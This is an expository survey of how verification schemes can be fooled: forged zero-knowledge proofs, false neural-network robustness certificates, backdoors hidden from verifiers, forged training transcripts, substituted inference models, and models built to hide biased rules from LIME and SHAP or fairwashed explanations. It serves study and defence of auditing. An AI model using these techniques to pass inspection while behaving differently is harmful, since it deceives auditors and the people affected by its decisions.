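Many legitimate systems use circuits that contain the hash because they rely on recursive proofs, in which one proof shows that the checker accepted another. This requires writing the checker, including its hash function, as a circuit. Green points out on Cryptography Engineering that such a circuit can't be described in the random oracle model, so the usual soundness proof doesn't apply to recursive systems.

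Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, does not expect the result to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still "highly contrived", but thinks it rules out any general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure. The known attack requires the forger to supply or influence the circuit, so a service that accepts circuits from strangers is more exposed than one that always uses the same published circuit.

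Designers have begun to add protection. A reader of Schneier's post noted that Polyhedra, the company behind Expander, had applied mitigations. In 2025 Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a version of Fiat–Shamir that also makes the prover solve a computational puzzle. They proved it secure in an idealised model that captures the known attacks, but a new kind of attack could fall outside it.

### How many samples are enough

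Many proof systems use hashes both to generate the challenges and to commit the prover to a record of the computation. The prover writes this record with added redundancy, so that any two valid records differ in many places. After the prover commits to the record, the checker inspects a few random positions. The number of positions depends on how far a false record must be from every valid one.

Some designers relied on a conjecture under which, for a code that doubles the length of the record, each sample halves the forger's chance of passing, so 100 samples would reduce it to 2<sup>−100</sup>. The proven bounds supported a factor of only about 0.71 per sample, or 2<sup>−50</sup> after 100 samples. This difference is serious under Fiat–Shamir because a well-funded forger can make 2<sup>50</sup> attempts in private.

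In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest conjectures of this kind. Their counterexamples don't provide a way to forge proofs in a deployed system, and slightly weaker conjectures may still be true. Designers can avoid relying on any such conjecture by taking enough samples for the proven bound, but this makes proofs longer and slower to check.

### Challenges fixed once, at setup

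Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Its original proofs took their main challenge from a setup procedure. The participants generated a random secret, published parameters that let people calculate with the secret without learning it, and then destroyed the secret. All later proofs used this secret as their main challenge. This makes proofs very short, but anyone who knows the secret can forge them. To reduce this risk, several people contribute randomness to such a setup, and the secret stays safe if at least one of them destroys their share.

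Zcash's setup made forgery possible even if no participant misbehaved. NVD's *CVE-2019-7167 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the setup produced extra values that let a cheating prover bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. These values were in the setup transcript, so The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019) describes access to that transcript as the condition for an attack.

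Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company that developed Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that it came from a research paper that many other projects had built on. Comparing the code with the paper would therefore not have revealed it. The company kept the flaw secret, removed it with an upgrade on 28 October 2018, and disclosed it on 5 February 2019. For about two years, an attacker could have created unlimited Zcash. It is still unknown whether anyone did, because the proofs hide the amounts that would show it.

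The first known thefts by forged proof also began with a faulty setup. In February 2026, someone drained 2.9 ether, or about $5,000, from Veil, a small service for private payments. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces this to the developers skipping the last step of the setup, which makes two of the parameters independent of each other. Without that step, the two parameters were equal, and the checker accepted proofs from people who knew no secret.

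Foom, a lottery that held much more money, had skipped the same step. Friendly hackers spotted this within days and emptied its contracts before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.5 million and calls it a rescue, while Rekt's *Default Settings* reports a loss of $2.26 million. A later scan of many blockchains found no other contract that had this fault and held much money. zkSecurity had often audited circuits without seeing the scripts that deploy them, and now insists on reviewing both.

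### Faults that no challenge can catch

Even a fresh, secret challenge tests only the statement the designers wrote down, and only if the checker uses the answers properly. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (April 2026) described a checker that took four values from the prover and used them in its final equation without comparing them with the trusted ones. An attacker could have forged a proof of any statement and created unlimited amounts of Dusk's currency, which had a market value of about $60 million.

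In May 2026, zkSecurity noted in *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* that nobody had yet stolen a million dollars from a live system of this kind. That may have changed the next month. In *Aztec Connect $2.2M Exploit* (2026), an anonymous writer, onchain-shadow, reports that an attacker took about $2.2 million from a retired Aztec Connect contract between 14 and 18 June. The writer blames a mismatch between the proof check and the code that released the money, which would mean that the proof system worked as designed.

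Zcash had another serious flaw in 2026, in Orchard, the part of the system that handles private payments. Orchard held about 4.5 million coins, or 27% of the supply, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026). Taylor Hornby, a security researcher hired to look for such flaws, found it on 29 May with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, explain that the circuit lacked a constraint on one calculation, so false inputs could pass. The proof system correctly proved the circuit's equations, but those equations did not express the rule the designers intended. In a private test, Hornby was able to create unlimited counterfeit coins that nobody could have detected.

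The flaw had existed since Orchard opened in May 2022, and developers completed an emergency fix by 2 June 2026. Wilcox and colleagues consider earlier exploitation unlikely, because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby used the newest tools as soon as they came out. This shows that the flaw was hard to find but doesn't rule out that someone found it before Hornby, and Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, wrote that there was no way of knowing.

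The developers responded with a replacement called Ironwood, which went live on 28 July and reuses the repaired circuit. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* describes a formal verification of that circuit in Lean. The verification addresses the kind of fault that Hornby found, as long as Zcash's written specification is right.

Ironwood also limits the damage from any old counterfeits. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that Orchard now allows only withdrawals. The network will not let more coins leave Orchard than entered it. If counterfeits exist, the last people to withdraw will find too few coins left. About 11% of the balance moved in the first two days, according to the investment firm Galaxy, which argues that if Orchard empties without any excess, that will prove nobody used the flaw. The proof is likely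 to remain incomplete, because some owners have probably lost their keys and will never withdraw, and counterfeit coins could leave in place of theirs without exceeding the limit.

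## Robustness certificates and training transcripts for neural networks

The proofs that passed through Zcash's faulty circuit were valid, but they established less than people thought. People can make a similar mistake with certificates for neural networks, because a true certificate can accompany a wrong answer.

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a picture the wrong label. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. A robustness certificate guarantees that the network gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given input. It does not guarantee that the label is correct, since a network that labels every picture "cat" would qualify for a certificate for every picture at any distance.

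The checker here is the program, usually called a verifier or certifier, that issues the certificates. A forger can choose the input and sometimes the network, as when a company submits its own network for approval.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a fast kind of certifier that needs only two numbers for each rival label. These are the margin, which is the gap between the winning label's score and the rival's, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of input movement. Suppose the margin is 3 and the constant is 8. Moving the input by 0.3 can change the margin by at most 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the rival cannot overtake the winner and the certifier issues a certificate. At a distance of 0.4, the change could reach 3.2, which exceeds the margin, so the certifier does not issue one.

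### Strong certificates for wrong labels

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) set out to obtain strong certificates for wrongly labelled images. Earlier attacks had kept the measured distance between the original and altered images small, the kind of change that certificates guard against. The new attack made changes that were large in total but smooth and nearly colourless, so that people would hardly notice them. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Adding 0.02 to each number makes the picture only slightly brighter but moves it a distance of 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1, which is more than the average certificate covered in the CIFAR-10 tests.

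The first target was randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and has the network label them all. The more the labels agree, the larger the distance it certifies. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore looked for altered images whose noisy copies would mostly get the same wrong label. They found one for every test image that the classifier labeled, and for 98.5% of those images when they allowed only changes in shades of grey.

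| Collection | Noise level | Average certified distance, original images | Average certified distance, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack images received stronger certificates than the originals at every noise level. The result was weaker on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. There, the attack images' certificates matched those of the originals only at the lowest noise level. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target labels per image to save computing time, so a fuller search might have done better.

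The second target was a group of networks trained with interval bounds. For these, the verifier lets every pixel vary by up to ε and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. It issues a certificate if no value in the final ranges would change the label. With ε at 2/255, the larger networks gave a correct, certified label to 46.1% of ordinary images on average, and a wrong, certified label to 50.2% of attack images. With ε at 8/255, the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. A certificate was therefore not a reliable sign of a correct label, since it was more common on the attack images.

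Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the certificates were still technically correct, because all images within the certified distance of each altered image had the same label as that image. The label changed beyond that distance, somewhere between the altered image and the original. The verifier receives only the altered image, so it cannot measure the distance to the original.

Certificates can also help an attacker directly. A certified distance of 0.5 means that no smaller change will alter the label, so the attacker can skip searching for one. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that exploits certificates. The attack produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

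### Exact proofs about inexact networks

Some certificates make false claims because the verifier treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network runs on rounded numbers. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, 10<sup>20</sup> + 2,020 − 10<sup>20</sup> comes to 0 when computed from left to right, because 10<sup>20</sup> + 2,020 rounds back to 10<sup>20</sup>. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 2,020. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its operations, and different software adds in different orders.

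Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this leads to false certificates for normally trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample in every case. They dimmed 64 images until MIPVerify only just certified them, then searched nearby for images that the network labelled differently. They repeated this for five implementations of the network's calculations from the PyTorch library.

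Jia and Rinard found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with CIFAR-10 photographs. One implementation, which trades accuracy for speed, accounted for 32 of the 82. These figures don't measure how often ordinary certificates are false, because Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

An incomplete verifier such as CROWN may leave a case undecided, which gives it some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN certified it wrongly, and they found counterexamples for all five implementations.

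Rounding errors can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a backdoor to a digit classifier that let a slight change to any image shift its label. The backdoor depended on a sum in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a small one. The solver inside the verifier MIPVerify rounded away the small number and treated the backdoor as permanently off. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example nearby, the same as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%.

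Zombori and colleagues defend against their own attack by changing every weight in the network by a tiny random amount before verifying it, so that the huge numbers no longer cancel exactly. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The change has about an even chance of permanently disabling the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify detected it on between 76% and 98% of the test images, depending on the size of the random change. An authority could approve the altered network instead of the original, so that its approval would hold even if the change had disabled a backdoor in the original. Zombori and colleagues expect that other defences are possible.

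Even a formally verified verifier can issue false certificates. Murray tested one that computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors, but its proof of correctness assumes that the network makes none either. The compositeness checker in the first section similarly relied on its machine to multiply correctly. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, too small to matter in practice. A search at the standard distances found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

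Murray then altered the networks so that some large numbers would cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a real computer. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates (2.5% of those issued) were false for a similar network that classifies clothing, and at least 370 (7.9%) were false for one that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

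Most leading verifiers share the faulty assumption that arithmetic is exact, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray names seven that do: α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV. Five of them entered the 2026 round of an annual contest for such tools, which α,β-CROWN won (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Murray also describes backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order in which it adds numbers, rather than by the input. A network with such a backdoor could behave well on an inspector's computer but badly on a customer's.

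### Allowing for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small safety margin guarantees nothing, because whoever designs the network can make its rounding errors larger than the margin. An example of such a margin is verifying a network at a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999. They suggest instead making the verifier round every calculation in the cautious direction, or restricting the network to values so coarse that rounding errors disappear.

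Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores for every input within the certified distance. In the earlier example, the margin was 3 and moving the input could reduce it by 2.4, leaving 0.6. If rounding could reduce the margin by another 0.7, the new certifier rejects the certificate. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false and certified nothing on the deliberately altered networks.

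However, it also rejects some inputs that are robust. The table shows the percentage of test images that got a correct, certified label, first assuming exact arithmetic and then allowing for rounding in the common 32-bit format. ERAN is an older verifier that also allows for rounding.

| Test images | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
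| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-Balanced) | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

ERAN's 32-bit figures are more favourable than they should be, because Murray used a modified version that undercounts its rounding errors. The two tools also measure distance differently, so it is fairest to compare how much each loses between its own two columns. Murray's certifier loses little except on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit numbers, neither tool loses anything. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network.

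The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory behind Murray's guarantee, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified. The theory also assumes standard rounding, covers only fairly simple networks, and excludes the specialised routines that many graphics processors (GPUs) use to save time.

Another approach is to verify the software that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, a common network file format, leaves out too many implementation details. Researchers who take this approach therefore usually write the network as a C program and apply general software verification tools. This is still difficult at scale. According to Murray, the largest network in the paper's benchmark had 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the problems.

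### Verifiers that supply proofs

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, so they can also contain ordinary bugs. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running that input through the network and looking at the label, but users have nothing comparable to check when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed the verifier Marabou so that it also writes a proof for a separate, simpler checker. Their small example has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> between 2 and 3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the second receives −2 times the first neuron's output. Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The claim is that the second neuron's output never lies between 0.25 and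 0.5. The proof splits into cases:

- If the first neuron is off, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is at most 0. But it can't be less than 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is outside the range.
- If both are on, the second neuron must receive at least 0. But it receives −2 times a number that is at least 1, so at most −2.

Every case is impossible, so the claim is true. A real proof may have thousands of cases, and Marabou supplies a list of multipliers for each one. The checker multiplies the network's equations by these numbers, adds the results and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. It must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, but it doesn't have to search for anything.

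Isac and colleagues tried this on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Marabou reported that 113 safety properties held, and its proofs contained more than 1.46 million cases. The checker rejected only 77 cases, in 16 of the proofs. A more exact solver then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts had been right even where its proofs were faulty. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The experiment left out some of Marabou's features because the proofs did not yet support them. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's initial simplification of each problem.

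A proof of this kind protects against mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but not against differences between exact arithmetic and the network's real calculations, because its equations describe a network that computes exactly. Users must also trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's proof checker was part of Marabou, and recommends writing such checkers in a language that makes it practical to prove them correct.

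Many of the fastest verifiers rely on abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose behaviour covers everything the original could do. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing proof-producing verifiers could not handle abstraction. It proposes two proofs, one that the simpler network is safe and one that it covers the original, but describes the work as preliminary. *TorchLean* (2026) brings the checking of certificates from CROWN-style verifiers into Lean. It defines both exact and rounded arithmetic there, so a user can state which one a guarantee refers to. GPU calculations still take place outside Lean.

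The 2026 competition did not require proofs, which Ladner and colleagues call "a longer term goal". The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. But a tool loses nothing if it wrongly reports that a property holds and no rival finds the counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer called Agate had 955.

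In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, to allow for rounding. Two contradictory answers could therefore both be right, one for the original limits and one for the relaxed ones. Since 2026, the input must meet its limits exactly. If the network's output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against a rival tool.

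Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built by "vibe coding", or having AI write the program, came second. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. As with Keel, proofs would mean that users don't have to trust the AI-written code.

### Re-running part of the training

Certificates describe a finished network, but a buyer or regulator may also want evidence of how it was trained. The developer may claim to own the model, or a contractor may charge for training it never did. Repeating the whole run would verify such claims, but it would take as much computation as the original training.

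In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each of which depends on a batch of examples. The trainer keeps a transcript with four parts:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training
- a list of the examples used between checkpoints, in order
- signatures of those examples, which tie the list to particular data
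- the settings, such as the network's design and the training method

The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the rule, which can be written as *d*(*θ*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *g*(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)) ≤ δ, where *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is a checkpoint, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the data used to train from it, *g* is the training procedure, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A valid transcript satisfies the rule at every checkpoint, but the verifier saves work by testing only some of them.

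The tolerance can't be zero, or an honest trainer would fail. GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in an order that can vary between machines and even between runs. *TAO* (2025) also mentions software that merges several operations into one. Each resulting difference is tiny, but it affects the weights the next step starts from.

Any tolerance large enough to accept honest trainers also gives a forger some freedom. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 checkpoints and the tolerance δ is 0.01. The forger can make each checkpoint slightly wrong in a direction that suits them, and the errors can add up to 10 over the whole run. Every comparison still passes because the checker tests only whether each step is plausible, although the claim is about the whole run.

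Hengrui Jia and colleagues had argued from experiments that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training. Rui Zhang and colleagues refuted this in a paper presented in 2022. They constructed a false history for a finished model, with checkpoints and data that passed the check, using much less work than training. The forged data passed because the checker confirmed that the listed examples led from one checkpoint to the next, but not that they had been chosen before training.

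*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Congyu Fang and colleagues, found that stricter verifier settings would stop the earlier forgeries, but demonstrated new ones that took less computation and worked across different settings. A scheme is sound only if its verifier can reliably tell honest training from an invented history that fits the same rule. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove a scheme sound without first solving open problems in the theory of how networks learn.

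In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed further checks on the data. One makes the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the examples, so that a forger can't choose a convenient order afterwards. Another relies on networks temporarily doing better on examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the examples listed before it, the trainer probably didn't use them. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove them sound against a forger who designs a transcript to pass them.

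Another option is to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. *TAO* mentions software libraries that always calculate in the same order, and a method that records rounding decisions during training so that a different GPU can reproduce the run exactly. The verifier could then set δ to zero, and the forger could no longer drift. But *TAO* notes that these methods slow the work down and take considerable engineering effort. They also don't show that the listed data is genuine.

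### Checking which model gave an answer

A customer who pays for answers from a large model could receive them from a cheaper one. Methods for verifying inference (running a trained model) are meant to detect this. They show which model produced an answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider sends a short code along with the text. The code summarises numbers that the model computed while generating the text. The method uses a locality-sensitive hash, which is designed to give matching results for nearly equal numbers, because even a tiny rounding difference would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash. The verifier runs the claimed model on the text and compares the results with the code, which takes much less time than generating the text.

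The code takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. A 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the model's internal numbers directly. In the experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the precision of the arithmetic, with no false alarms. These results do not bound the false-accept rate for a provider who has read the checking code and looks for a substitution that produces similar numbers.

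*TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, such as multiplying two matrices. It combines mathematical limits on rounding error with tighter thresholds taken from measurements on real hardware. The mathematical limits should accept every honest result, but they also let a forger make larger changes to a result without being rejected. The measured thresholds allow only smaller changes, at the risk of rejecting an unusual but honest run.

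To save work, *TAO* accepts a result unless someone disputes it, so a false result stands if nobody challenges it. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single operation, with hashes that prevent either from changing its earlier figures. If each round halved the range, ten rounds would be enough to find one disputed operation among 1,000. The checker then has to examine only that operation.

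## Explanations that hide what a model does

Methods for verifying inference can show which model produced a decision. Someone who is refused a loan will also want to know why, and whether their sex or race played a part. The bank can offer an explanation, such as "your income was too low", as evidence that the model decided on acceptable grounds. The customer or regulator who checks this evidence often relies on a standard explanation tool with public code.

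### How LIME and SHAP query a model

LIME and SHAP are two popular tools for this purpose. Both treat the model as a black box, so they only send it inputs and record its answers. To explain one decision, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the person's record by randomly changing the age, income and other features.
2. It asks the model for a decision on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
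4. It looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces the model's answers on the copies.

LIME chooses the formula *g* that minimises Σ *π*(*x*′)·(*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))<sup>2</sup> + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the model, the sum runs over the altered copies *x*′, *π*(*x*′) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. If race has a coefficient of −0.42 and every other coefficient is 0, the explanation is that race alone drove the decision.

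SHAP makes its copies by replacing some of the person's values with values from a background sample, and it weights the copies using principles from game theory. Its feature scores must add up to the difference between this person's result and the average result. If the average result is 0.6 and this applicant's is 0.2, the scores must add up to −0.4, for example −0.3 for income and −0.1 for age.

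Both tools assume that the model treats altered records the same way as real ones. But an altered record can be unrealistic, such as one showing a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and a model can treat it differently for that reason.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that hid a biased rule from both explanation tools. Each model guessed whether a record was real, then applied the biased rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. The tools tested the models mostly on artificial records, so the results mostly reflected the harmless rule.

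The biased rules were extreme. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the rule predicted reoffending from race alone. On Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 American communities, it predicted violent crime from race. On German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, it predicted credit risk from gender. Slack and colleagues built separate versions to fool LIME and SHAP. In the table, "misled" means that the tool no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature.

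| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Real cases decided by the biased rule (LIME version) | Real cases decided as the biased rule would (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The models built to fool LIME applied the biased rule to every real test case, yet LIME gave harmless explanations for nearly all of them. The models built to fool SHAP departed from the biased rule in up to a quarter of real cases. SHAP was also harder to mislead when the harmless rule used two features instead of one, and the attack then succeeded 67% of the time on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

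Changing LIME's or SHAP's settings did not expose the COMPAS models, but switching tools sometimes did, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that several combinations of the two tools were better at detecting the bias, possibly because of this difference. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a newer explanation method, tests it on the same three datasets and claims that it is invulnerable to this kind of masking. That claim needs testing against models designed to fool the new method.

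### Fairwashing

A company can also leave its model alone and offer a misleading explanation of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name. They imagined a company facing complaints from a group of people and wrote a program that looks for a short list of if-then rules to show them. The program favours rules that score well on two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give the same decision.
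- Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, |*P*(*ŷ* = 1 | *s* = 1) − *P*(*ŷ* = 1 | *s* = 0)|, where *ŷ* is the decision and *s* marks the group.

The best rules matched 90.8% of the decisions of a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000, and cut the unfairness between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. They matched only 74.8% of the decisions of a model that predicted reoffending, though they cut the unfairness between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080. The second result is much weaker, because an explanation that is wrong about one person in four should not convince a careful auditor.

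An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide discrimination. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for loans, and 60% of each group earn more than a threshold. The bank's model approves every man above the threshold but only half of the women above it. The bank says it approves everyone above the threshold.

| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Decision under the stated rule |
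|---|---|---|---|
| Men above the threshold | 480 | Approve | Approve |
| Men below the threshold | 320 | Reject | Reject |
| Women above the threshold | 60 | Approve | Approve |
| Women above the threshold | 60 | Reject | Approve |
| Women below the threshold | 80 | Reject | Reject |

The rule matches 940 of the 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 94%. The model approves 60% of men and 30% of women, so its unfairness is 0.30, while the rule's is 0. All 60 mismatches are women whom the model rejected despite their income.

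Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem, since fidelity is 100% for men and 70% for women. In general, if an explanation's unfairness is lower than the model's by some amount, the two groups' mismatch rates must add up to at least that amount. For the income model, they must total at least 7.2 percentage points. But an auditor who has the model's decisions for both groups can calculate the model's unfairness directly, without the explanation.

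A larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), also found overall fidelity to be a poor warning sign. It tested four kinds of model on four datasets and explained the models with simple formulas as well as rules. Formulas with at most half the model's unfairness still matched more than 92% of its decisions on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The credit-card result means little, because those models had an unfairness of only about 0.03.

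The forged explanations also worked nearly as well for people outside the group they were designed for, so an auditor can't rely on a second, secret group to expose them. They often fit other models too. One formula that matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on the income data matched between 93% and 95% of the decisions of three other models. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest looking for the fairest explanation that still has high fidelity. If it is much fairer than the model, the company could fairwash the model, but this doesn't show that it has.

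### What a customer can test from outside

In the loan example, a rejected woman above the threshold could see that the bank's rule should have approved her. A bank that answers each customer privately can avoid this by choosing a different rule for each. The 2019 program did this for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. For each woman, it found rules that gave the same answer as the model and had zero unfairness among the people most similar to her.

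Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a customer with only one answer can't detect such a lie. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They assume the customer can check that the explanation fits both the customer's own data and the decision. After making a discriminatory decision, the company can always invent a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same answer in this case, and explain that model instead. Such models are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore those features agree with any given decision.

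Comparing several answers can reveal the lie. If the bouncer blames one person's shoes for turning them away but admits someone else in the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they are identical in every permitted feature but get different decisions. Every discriminatory model has at least one such pair, but finding it could, in the worst case, require trying every possible input.

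Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and replaced applicants' sensitive features with those of other real applicants. Swapping all four features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status) changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that to be 99% confident of finding a change if one exists, a user would need 160 pairs when all four features are swapped and 2,555 when only sex and marital status are. The reported rates imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700, but even those are more than most customers could try. A company could also block anyone who sent that many queries.

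These figures come from ordinary networks that relied little on the sensitive features. A model that judged people by race alone, like those of Slack and colleagues, would give different outputs for the first pair, provided it classified both records as real people. Outside tests are therefore most useful for detecting the worst discrimination. They also require the user to know which features the model uses. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a finding that Facebook's advertising system used up to 893 features.

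Customers could pool their results, but this may not be enough for complicated models. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses auditors who collect many decisions and explanations and check that they are consistent. When records have many features, these auditors can need an enormous number of queries. An important reason is that each explanation covers only a small region around one person, so two customers' explanations may not overlap enough to be compared.

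### Explanations chosen by an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Many explanations are defensible, so a company with an interest in the outcome may not need to lie and can pick the explanation that suits it.

The company can choose the explanation tool, its settings, the background sample and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues ran four tools on the same decision by the same model and got markedly different answers about which features mattered. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher" for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction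 could differ between them.

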